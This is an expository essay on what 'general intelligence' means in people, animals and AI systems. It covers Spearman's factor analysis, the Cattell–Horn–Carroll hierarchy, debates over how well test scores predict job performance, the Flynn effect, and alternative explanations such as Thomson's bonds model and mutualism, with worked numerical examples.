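# General Intelligence in Animals, Children and Machines, and Whether One Number Can Measure It

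## Four meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is a mind's ability, or supposed ability, to deal with many kinds of problems, as distinct from a skill that helps with only one kind. Psychologists developed the idea for people, mostly schoolchildren and others who could take a test. Researchers on animal behaviour later applied it to rats and apes, and computer scientists applied it to machines. The three groups do not always mean the same thing by it.

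A chimpanzee, a four-year-old girl and a large language model (a program that has learnt from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) are each better than the other two at something, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask which is the most intelligent. The chimpanzee can find enough to eat in a West African forest, where the girl would go hungry and the model has no hands to pick fruit. Only the girl can fetch the red cup from the kitchen when told to, because an untrained chimpanzee does not understand the sentence and the model on its own cannot walk. Only the model can translate a contract into Portuguese.

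One widely used definition comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a 25-point statement signed by 52 academics. The Wall Street Journal printed it in December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence in American life. The statement defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It distinguished this capability from book learning and test-taking skill, and described it in everyday terms as catching on, or figuring out what to do.

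Gottfredson sent out 131 invitations and had 100 replies by the deadline. Of the 48 people who declined to sign, 7 thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and 4 rejected its concept of general intelligence. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that the statement's definition has since become broadly accepted, but Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, still describe a widely accepted definition as hard to achieve. The American Psychological Association's 1995 definition, which *Intelligence as a Developing Function* reproduces, covers much the same abilities but begins with the fact that people differ in them. It adds that one person's performance also varies with the occasion and the domain.

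Gottfredson's definition describes something a person has, while the Association's describes a way in which people differ. The single term "general intelligence" obscures this distinction and others. It can mean a pattern of correlations in a population, a common cause inside each mind, breadth of present competence, or the ability to learn new things.

### A pattern across a population

The correlational meaning is based on correlations between test scores. A test battery is a set of different tests that the same subjects all take, such as tests of vocabulary, mental arithmetic and rotating shapes in the head. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is positive when people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, negative when they tend to do badly, and zero when there is neither tendency. Among people, scores on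 mental tests nearly all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, which Charles Spearman first reported in 1904.

A factor is a dimension computed from the correlations to summarise them, and it gives each person one score. The general factor is the single dimension that summarises the positive manifold among individuals in one population. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor.

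Suppose a battery has ten tests and every pair of them correlates at 0.4. If one factor accounts for the whole pattern, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so each loading must be the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. Squaring the loading gives the variance explained, which is the share of the spread in people's scores on a test that goes with their standing on the factor. Here that share is 40%, and the other 60% comes from narrower abilities and chance. The example is realistic, since Burkart and colleagues put the usual figure for human batteries at around 40%.

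Many studies use the first principal component, which is closely related to the factor. It is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most total variance. With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, its share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which in the example comes to 46%. This is higher than the factor's 40% because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. For the same reason, ten uncorrelated tests would still yield a first principal component with a 10% share, so the percentage means little unless one knows the number of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists this component, or the first factor, as the ideal index of general intelligence, and a total score from a mixed test or a single test that loads highly as acceptable alternatives.

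AI researchers test systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. The same arithmetic that applies to people's scores on tests also applies to AI models' scores on benchmarks.

Under this meaning, the question about the chimpanzee, the girl and the model has no answer, because a factor score shows where an individual stands within a population, and the three belong to different populations. The factor could never have been discovered from a single person, as Arthur Jensen, one of its best-known defenders, wrote.

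### A cause inside the mind

People who call a friend intelligent usually mean that something in the friend's head makes their test scores high, not just that the scores rank high in a distribution. A common cause is a single capacity inside a mind that would explain why its test scores rise and fall together. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, describe the classical theory in roughly these terms, as a stable trait that can't be observed directly and that produces the scores. In 2004 the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa went further, proposing that general intelligence is a mechanism that evolution gave every human being for handling novel problems, such as a bush fire after a lightning strike or a river in sudden flood.

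Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (*g* is the usual symbol for the general factor), answered that Kanazawa had mistaken a variable for a mechanism. A heart is a mechanism that every healthy person has inside them, whereas the general factor is a variable on which each person has a position. They compare it to birth weight, differences in which may cause differences in later health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might still correctly infer birth weight as a factor behind those outcomes, but that would not mean birth weight was a mechanism inside each person.

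A relation that holds across people can even be reversed within each person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. Anyone who speeds up makes more mistakes, yet fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because skilled typists are both quick and accurate. Borsboom (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, describes a more direct demonstration by Peter Molenaar and colleagues. They simulated a population in which each person's scores varied over time according to that person's own structure, with up to four factors. When they analysed the differences between these people, one factor was enough to fit the data. The simulation shows that a general factor can fit the differences between people even if their individual minds have no such factor, though it is not evidence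 that real human minds vary this much in structure.

Weinberger rejects the separation, objecting that if an unobserved variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each subject. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits the objection with making clear how much such models assume. In 2009 Borsboom judged that differences between people provide no evidence about structures within them. He and Haslbeck now accept that such differences narrow the range of theories worth holding, and point out that much of the case against smoking rested on comparisons between people. They still hold that the theory of the general factor explains why test items correlate, but not why John got a particular item right.

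Scores alone will not show whether animals, children and machines each have such a capacity, or whether it is the same capacity in all three.

### Breadth and learning

Computer scientists have tended to use the term more plainly, to mean breadth. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues described general intelligence as the ability to apply the same core set of cognitive resources to a wide range of tasks. They contrasted this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Ke Jie but could not use its skill outside Go. AI systems have become far broader since then, but the distinction between strength and breadth still applies. One can look for breadth in a single agent, without a population to compare it with. The difficulty is in choosing the tasks, since a list heavy on forest foraging favours a chimpanzee over an AI model, while one heavy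 on paperwork does the opposite. Formal definitions for machines try to fix that choice in advance.

The ability to learn new things is different again, because it concerns what an agent will be able to do after some experience. It is part of Gottfredson's definition and the main part of Burkart and colleagues' definition for animals, which covers gaining new knowledge from the physical or social surroundings, using it to act effectively in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and solving novel problems. To compare how well the chimpanzee, the girl and the model learn, one would have to give them a task new to all three and see how far each got, and after how much practice. Psychologists make a related distinction between a person's fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised ability (using knowledge already acquired).

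### Cases in which the meanings come apart

If a woman who speaks four languages, plays good chess and can mend an engine were copied a thousand times, with the same genes and memories, all the copies would score alike on the ten tests, apart from random slips. Because the copies don't differ in ability, there would be no positive manifold and no general factor, although each would be as able as the original. Borsboom's principle is that any study of individual differences gives null results in a fully homogeneous population, which has no variability from which to extract a factor. Borsboom uses height as a comparison. If an epidemic left one survivor, the heritability of height would be gone, because heritability describes variation, but the survivor would be just as tall. In practice, copies of one language model are close to being a homogeneous population of this kind.

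A general factor also does not measure how able a population is. Halving everyone's score on every test would leave every correlation between tests unchanged, so a population with low ability could have the same general factor as one with high ability.

An agent can have breadth without strength, or the reverse. A program that solved the easiest tenth of the problems in every field, and no others, would be very broad but nearly useless. AlphaGo was very strong at Go but could do nothing else. Strength, or capability, is the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and breadth, or generality, is how evenly it succeeds across kinds of task up to a given difficulty.

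A newborn has almost no competence, yet Borsboom and Dolan remark that by about age three, normal children in normal circumstances have acquired a language without effort. A digging wasp is competent but rigid. It measures the hole where it will place a larva and its prey, but Burkart and colleagues report that it has to restart the whole sequence if interrupted. One can imagine a mind made up entirely of such routines, each good for only one kind of problem. With enough of them, it would have wide competence, but no common cause behind that competence and little ability to learn.

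These cases show only that the four meanings are logically separate. In people, they may well go together. Burkart and colleagues note that researchers generally treat the general factor as an estimate of reasoning and flexibility because it correlates strongly with them in humans. They think researchers still need to test that link separately in other animals, particularly primates.

### What a single metric could be

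A single metric should at least produce a ranking. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007) explains that we can rank everyone in one order if ability has one dimension, but that the task becomes vastly more complex with more than one. A ranking could place the model above the girl and the girl above the chimpanzee without showing how large the gaps were.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, although it can look like more than a ranking because it is a number. Test makers set the average of a reference population at 100, and on most tests 15 points equal one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Gottfredson says about 3% of Americans score above 130. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* points out that such scores are relative to the human population, not absolute measurements. If everyone became twice as good at everything,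 the next edition of the test would set the average back to 100.

An interval scale has equal units. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale. The most ambitious metric of general intelligence would have equal units and work across kinds of mind, so that a score of 50 meant the same amount of the same thing in an ape, a child and a program. Psychologists who compare groups of people have a similar requirement, called measurement invariance, that a test measure the same thing on the same scale in each group.

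Another option is a cognitive profile, which scores each ability separately and gives no total. Shevlin and colleagues suggest comparing animals with machines using profiles of the kinds of learning each can manage.

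## The general factor in human test scores

In the 1890s psychologists tried to measure mental ability with simple laboratory tests, such as telling two weights apart, but mostly failed to connect the results with intelligence in ordinary life. At Columbia University, the average correlation between students' test scores and their course marks was only 0.06. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed poor measurement. The Columbia team had put each student through 22 tests in 45 minutes, while also recording the shape of the student's nose, ears and lips.

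### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman tested 123 people, most of them children. The 24 oldest pupils of a Berkshire village school came to his house one at a time and judged which of two notes was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He used rankings to estimate their intelligence. The schoolmaster ranked the children for cleverness in school. The oldest girl ranked the others for sharpness and common sense out of school, and the second oldest child then did the same, coming in as she left so that they could not confer. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, Spearman used examination results, adjusted for age.

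In the village, the sensory tests correlated with the intelligence rankings at an average of 0.38. Spearman argued that measurement error had lowered this figure, since two rankings that disagree with each other cannot both agree closely with a third. His correction divides the correlation between two kinds of measure by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each kind. The intelligence rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so the corrected figure is 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and Spearman attributed the small excess to chance. He concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was also what the intelligence rankings had in common.

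He checked the method by having a man and a woman shoot at a target with numbered bands, both aiming at the same series of numbers. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the correction raised this to 1.00, the correct value. The method works when the inputs are accurate, but Spearman's inputs came from only 24 children. If the 0.25 had been 0.35, which could easily happen by chance in such a small group, the corrected figure would have been 0.87. Later psychologists kept the correction but not the conclusion that telling notes apart is nearly the same as intelligence.

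His other argument lasted better. It rests on 22 boys at the preparatory school who were all taking music lessons, and on these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

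If all six measures depend on one ability to different degrees, those that depend on it more should correlate more strongly with all the others. The correlations should then shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. They do, except that mathematics correlates slightly better with music than with pitch. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else each activity needs is specific to it. He left open whether he had found one function or several, and put off the question of what it was.

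### Four tests and one factor

Spearman later turned this pattern into an exact test. Take four tests with loadings on a single factor of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for remembering digits. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives the correlations that the factor implies:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
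| Puzzles | | | 0.30 |

Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 or 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168 because each product multiplies the same four loadings together. Checking that these products are equal is called the tetrad test, after the four tests involved. The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 gives 0.64, the square of its loading of 0.8. The squares of the four loadings are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, so the factor explains about 44% of the variance on average.

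For the boys' four school subjects, the same three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With 22 boys, the differences could be due to chance.

Suppose that good schooling improves both vocabulary and arithmetic scores, in addition to the effect of the general factor, so that the two correlate at 0.70 instead of 0.56. The first product rises to 0.21 while the other two stay at 0.168. Unequal products like these mean that some of the tests share something that the rest lack. If the products are equal, that shows only that one factor is enough to reproduce the correlations, and theories without a common cause can predict the same pattern.

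### From one factor to a hierarchy

One result in Spearman's own data did not fit his theory. At the preparatory school, two Latin exercises shared something that two French exercises did not, and vice versa. He estimated that the common elements in Latin and in French overlapped by only 74%. Cyril Burt and others soon found many more such clusters in larger data sets, and by 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that there were "group factors", abilities that some tests share but not all.

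In a Scottish sample that took 11 tests from David Wechsler's adult intelligence scale, all 55 correlations between tests were positive, from 0.14 to 0.72, and the general factor explained about 48% of the variance. But two of the tests, copying patterns with blocks and assembling a jigsaw, correlated at 0.58. The general factor alone would predict only 0.39, the product of their loadings on it (0.70 and 0.56). Presumably both tests also draw on some spatial ability.

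In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to do without the general factor. He proposed seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. He could do this because many different sets of factors can reproduce the same table of correlations equally well, and he chose the set in which each factor matched a cluster of similar tests. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.6, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. Thurstone's approach yields a verbal factor and a spatial factor but no general factor. Yet by Spearman's correction, the two abilities correlate at 0.3/√(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.5. When Thurstone eventually allowed the abilities to correlate, a general factor reappeared, this time derived from the correlations between the abilities.

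In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability into fluid and crystallised ability. His student John Horn helped him add other broad abilities, including ones for vision, hearing and speed. Horn never accepted a single factor above them, and called total scores hodgepodges.

In 1993 John Carroll published a survey that re-analysed more than 460 data sets, and most later work builds on it. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, describes the three levels of ability he arrived at. General intelligence is at the top, eight broad abilities (including fluid ability, crystallised ability, memory and processing speed) are in the middle, and over 70 narrow abilities are at the bottom. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review of African research, lists 19 countries as sources of Carroll's data, and South Africa is the only African one.

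Kevin McGrew combined Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's in 1997 to form what became known as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. According to *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, the merger grew out of consultations between Carroll, Horn and the developers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests, aimed at bringing the design and interpretation of tests closer to theory and research. A later version has 16 broad abilities. The model is now the most widely recognised classification of human mental abilities, and researchers have used it to score AI systems. Carroll thought the general factor was real and Horn did not. The merger did not settle their disagreement, and psychologists can use the list of broad abilities without taking a side.

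### Whether the battery matters

The general factor would be of little interest if every battery of tests produced a different one. Carroll thought that each data set's general factor depended partly on the tests used. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and four colleagues examined this in a group of people who had all taken three different batteries. They computed a general factor from each battery and found that the three were completely correlated.

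*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. The men were of similar age and rather similar ability, and the batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity but few that used words. Even so, the general factors from four of the batteries correlated with one another at 0.95 or more. Correlations with the fifth, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has just four sets of very similar pattern puzzles, were as low as 0.77.

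This is the strongest evidence that the general factor is not an accident of one battery. If two batteries are broad enough, people who score high on the factor from one will score high on the factor from the other, even when the tests look quite different. The exception is consistent with this, because a battery with only one kind of puzzle can't average out whatever is peculiar to that puzzle. The finding has two limits. The correlations are between factors, from which the analysis has removed most of the measurement error, so the men's total scores would agree less well. And all the batteries came from psychologists and test makers with similar ideas about what to test, so agreement between them is weak evidence about abilities that none of them included.

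### What the scores predict

Alfred Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French pupils who needed extra help, and such tests are still best at predicting how well people learn. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes the tests as objective and reliable predictors of learning and of success in life.

Researchers still disagree about how well test scores predict performance at work. For about 25 years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covered only studies from this century (153 samples and 40,740 people), reported 0.22. If scores and performance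 both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60% with 0.31 and 57% with 0.22, compared with 50% by chance.

Most of the disagreement is about how much to raise the correlation to correct for hiring. Employers tend to hire the stronger applicants, so the workers in a study usually differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. If the workers' scores spread only two-thirds as widely as the applicants', the usual formula raises a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had seldom used the test in question to hire them, so the spread of scores should have shrunk only slightly, but earlier reviewers had applied the large corrections that suit studies of applicants.

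Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, objected that this was an assumption and that data existed to check it. By their count, 88% of the studies behind the new estimate for cognitive ability used one US government test battery, whose manual gives the spread of scores in every sample. Those spreads were narrower than the working population's. Ones and Viswesvaran also suspect that journals since 2000 have favoured studies with surprising results, which would bias the newer data downwards. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's group replied to other critics that they favour correcting when the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't report how the workers were originally chosen. The argument continued with *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues,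 2025), which again defended the tests' use in hiring and admissions.

The correlation also depends on how job performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites older data in which ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks, but at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues reply that a hands-on test shows what workers can do at their best, not what they usually do. Both may be right, in which case ability is more closely related to how well people can do a job than to how well they usually do it.

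The old figure of 0.51 is probably too high for supervisors' ratings in today's jobs, but how much too high depends on a correction that researchers still dispute. None of them thinks the true figure is zero. Before any correction, the average correlation in this century's studies was 0.16.

### Gould, Gardner and Sternberg

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on the general factor in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing, because they talked about a summary of some correlations as though it were a quantity of something in the head. He also argued that the factor was optional, since Thurstone had described the same scores without it.

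Gould was writing about the harm this mistake had done. Lewis Terman, who drew on Spearman's factor when he adapted Binet's test for American children, hoped that testing would help stop "feeble-minded" people from having children. Many American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws, under which doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century. Officials used low test scores as evidence against some of them. This history is one reason the concept is still so contested, although it does not affect whether the correlations exist.

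The argument from Thurstone is weaker than Gould made it sound. Anyone can choose factors that leave out the general one, but those factors still correlate with each other, and the correlations need an explanation. Arthur Jensen and other defenders also replied that scientists often work with quantities they can't observe directly, and that what counts is whether the quantity behaves consistently and predicts anything. The general factor does fairly well by that standard, given the results from the Dutch seamen and from workplaces. But neither result shows that the factor is a single thing inside each person, so Gould's charge still holds against anyone who infers that from correlations alone.

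Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg objected more to what the tests leave out. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as prodigies and patients who had lost one ability through brain damage but kept the others. Sternberg distinguished analytical, creative and practical intelligence, and argued that ordinary tests mainly measure analytical intelligence. He and his colleagues tested children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the children used on themselves and one another. The children's scores had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with their scores on conventional tests.

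Critics usually reply to Gardner that several of his intelligences correlate with one another when psychologists test them, so they are not as independent as he claimed. In Spearman's table, for example, music correlated with every other measure, at between 0.40 and 0.63. Its correlations were the lowest overall, however, so Gardner had some reason to treat it as distinctive. Psychologists also found that Sternberg's own tests of the three intelligences correlated with one another and with ordinary tests. The Kenyan result is harder to answer, although it is one study of one kind of knowledge, and children who spend more time at school may have less time to learn about plants. It does show that the positive manifold need not extend to every useful ability in every society.

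Research on hiring partly supports Sternberg. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, tests of job knowledge (0.40) and structured interviews (0.42), in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predicted performance better than ability tests (0.31). Ones and Viswesvaran reply that ability is a main cause of job knowledge, because abler people learn it faster.

### Rising scores

In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that average scores on intelligence tests had been rising for decades. This rise is known as the Flynn effect. People who take both an old and a new edition of the same test score higher on the old one, because the test makers set its average using an earlier, lower-scoring generation. Later generations also score higher than earlier ones on the same edition.

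*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that the gains averaged about three IQ points a decade, with three to four points for fluid ability and two for crystallised. At three points a decade, an average child of 1930 would score about 79 by the norms of 2000, not far above the usual cut-off of around 70 for intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that half the children of 1930 were less able than that in everyday life. The rise was also too fast for genetic change to explain, so schooling, nutrition, health care and other environmental factors must account for much of it.

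Whether general intelligence itself rose is a separate question, which the four-test example might help answer. If the whole population moved up by one standard deviation on the general factor and nothing else changed, vocabulary scores would rise by 0.8 of a standard deviation, arithmetic by 0.7, puzzles by 0.6 and digits by 0.5, in proportion to each test's loading. If puzzles rose most and vocabulary least, something more specific than the general factor must have changed as well.

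Earlier studies of this question contradicted one another. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *To g or Not to g?*, using records of 1,187 twins from the Louisville area who were tested repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15, from 1957 to 1999. Some of the children had taken more than one edition of Wechsler's test for children, so the team could look for the Flynn effect in both ways, and found it in both. The gains were not strictly proportional to the loadings, because scores on subtests with pictures, blocks and puzzles rose more than the loadings predicted and scores on verbal subtests rose less. A rise in the general factor could therefore explain part of the Flynn effect, but not all of it. The sample was about 90% white and came from one city, so the exact pattern may differ elsewhere.

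Some psychologists suspect that abilities are also becoming less correlated as people specialise more, which would weaken the positive manifold. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, looked for this in data from 1,392 Austrians who took the same test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose in every domain between 2005 and 2018. The share of variance that a single factor explained in their analysis fell from 0.908 to 0.892, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

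The rise has since slowed or stopped in some countries, and reports from several, including Denmark, Finland and the United States, describe stagnation or decline. Both rises and declines need careful interpretation, because a question can become easier or harder for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a word going out of use. French adults' scores on Wechsler's test appeared to fall between 1999 and 2009, but Andrzejewski and colleagues report that the decline disappeared on re-analysis. Some questions had worked differently for the two groups, so the test had failed the requirement of measurement invariance.

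## Why test scores correlate: one cause or many

Scores on mental tests correlate, as they would if they had a common cause, and many psychologists have concluded that they do have one. They may be right, but the statistician David Bartholomew pointed out that some other mechanism could have produced the correlations, just as a street may be wet from a burst water main rather than rain.

Several such mechanisms are now precise enough that one can calculate the correlations they would produce.

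### Thomson's bonds

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson described the earliest alternative in 1916, after experiments with dice. He supposed that the mind contains very many independent elements, which he called bonds. He never settled on what a bond was, but he mentioned genes, pieces of information, practised skills and small habits of thought. Each test draws on a random share of the bonds, and a person's score is the total strength of those bonds. Two tests correlate because some bonds contribute to both. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) covers the long dispute with Spearman that followed.

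Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, which all vary equally from person to person and are uncorrelated with one another. A vocabulary test uses 640 of them and an arithmetic test uses 490. If both tests draw their bonds at random, they will share about 314 (49% of 640). The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, or 314/√(640 × 490), which is 0.56. In general, two tests that use shares *p* and *q* of the bonds have an expected correlation of √(*pq*). If puzzles use 36% of the bonds and digits 25%, this formula gives all six correlations in the four-test example exactly, from 0.56 down to 0.30.

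These scores would pass Spearman's tetrad test, and one factor would reproduce them perfectly, even though no single thing in the mind affects all four tests. Vocabulary's loading of 0.8 would just be the square root of its share of the bonds. It would also equal the correlation between the vocabulary score and the total strength of all 1,000 bonds, so the general factor would represent that total. Thomson similarly described the general factor as, so to speak, the whole mind, with the tests as parts of it.

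Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's bonds model after decades of neglect in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). The sequel, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), concluded that the bonds model and the general factor are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory of bonds. First, only tests that use many bonds should load highly on the general factor, but some very narrow tests do too. Second, similar tests should share the most bonds, yet repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while searching a display and searching one's memory correlate strongly. Third, brain damage should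 weaken every ability a little, but it sometimes destroys one and spares the rest. The first two objections are fairly weak because they assume that one can tell which bonds a test uses by looking at it. The third is stronger, at least against bonds scattered at random. Thomson's later suggestion that education and experience organise the bonds into clusters would help answer it and would also explain group factors.

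Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain. If any bond can contribute to any test, each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the theory just divides the general factor into pieces. Cyril Burt made the same objection in 1940, saying that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if one insists it consists of grains. Tredoux adds that solving a hard problem usually takes several steps in the right order, and simply applying more bonds would not produce that sequence.

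Thomson replied that he meant much more than that the general factor was composite, and the two theories do make different predictions. An increase in a common cause would raise all four scores in proportion to their loadings, while a stronger bond would raise scores only on the tests that use it. Two people with the same total could also have very different strengths. Still, Thomson was less opposed to Spearman than his reputation suggests. He ended his 1947 obituary of Spearman by remarking that there probably was a general factor of intelligence.

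### Shalizi's critique

The statistician Cosma Shalizi brought Thomson's model to a wider audience in 2007 with an online essay that called the general factor a statistical myth. He pointed out that whenever all the correlations in a battery are positive, the first principal component must give every test a positive weight, so finding such a component adds no information beyond the fact that the correlations are positive. He also argued that test makers partly create the positive manifold themselves, because they judge a new intelligence test by whether it correlates with the old ones. Finally, he simulated a version of Thomson's model with many independent abilities and showed that it produces an apparently impressive general factor.

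The most detailed reply came in 2013 from a blogger who writes as Dalliard. Dalliard accepted the mathematics but pointed out that it doesn't require the correlations to be positive, so the positive manifold is still a discovery about people. The charge against test makers also fits the history poorly. Thurstone's tests of supposedly separate abilities mostly correlated, and so did those of J. P. Guilford, who later proposed more than a hundred abilities. The simulation shows only that independent abilities could produce the pattern.

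Shalizi is right that a factor analysis can't establish a common cause, and the replies don't really dispute this. His claim about test makers is less convincing for ordinary cognitive tests, though it may be stronger for abilities that Western test makers have seldom measured, such as the Kenyan children's knowledge of herbal medicines.

In a 2010 note, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi also suggests a way to tell the models apart. If one factor lies behind four tests, people's expected scores should fall along a line in four-dimensional space, whereas if there are more bonds than tests, they can fall anywhere. He warns that he may have missed something, and that in both models chance would move people's actual scores away from their expected ones. Repeated testing would average out the chance errors, but not the effects of stable abilities specific to each test, which Spearman's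 theory allows and which would also move people off the line.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because each one measures many bonds at once. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that the abilities themselves become correlated during childhood, because each helps the others to develop. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can work out better strategies, which then make the child's memory more efficient.

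In their analogy, small lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and a greater variety of plants. A factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist could explain it without a single hidden cause. Plants can help keep the water clean, and clean water lets more plants grow.

The model applies an equation from ecology to each ability *i*:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

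Here *x*ᵢ is the ability's present level, and the left side is how fast it is changing. The part before the plus sign describes how the ability would grow alone. *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach, perhaps because of the size or speed of the brain systems involved, and *a*ᵢ controls how quickly it gets there. As *x*ᵢ approaches *K*ᵢ, the bracket shrinks to zero and this growth stops. The part after the plus sign adds the help from all the other abilities. *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*, and multiplying it by *x*ⱼ means a well-developed ability helps more than a poorly developed one. People differ in *a* and *K*, but *M* is the same for everyone.

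Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives, or *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. With two abilities that help each other equally, this gives

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *MK*₂)/(1 − *M*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *MK*₁)/(1 − *M*²).

If *M* is 0.2, someone with limits of 10 and 10 ends up at 12.5 on both abilities. Someone with limits of 12 and 10 reaches about 14.6 and 12.9, so the higher limit on one ability also raises the other ability. If the two limits vary equally across the population but are independent, the final levels still correlate because both limits contribute to both abilities. The correlation is 2*M*/(1 + *M*²), which is about 0.38 when *M* is 0.2.

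Weak mutual help is enough to produce a general factor when there are many abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits on each ability and an *M* of 0.05 between every pair. With two abilities, that would give a correlation of only 0.10, but with 16 the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data. The results looked almost the same in a second simulation with no mutual help, where the limits correlated at 0.5 as they would if they had a common cause. When the team made help stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, they found group factors with a general factor above them, much like the hierarchy in real test scores. Some abilities could hinder one another without removing the positive manifold, as long as most effects were helpful.

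However, the size of the correlations is very sensitive to *M*. According to the equation for final levels, all 16 abilities reach four times their limits on average when *M* is 0.05. At 0.065 they reach forty times their limits and correlate at 0.99, and above about 0.067 they grow forever. Correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 require an *M* between about 0.042 and 0.055. Van der Maas and colleagues note that adding small random disturbances prevents endless growth, but it is still a little surprising that human development should fall in so narrow a range.

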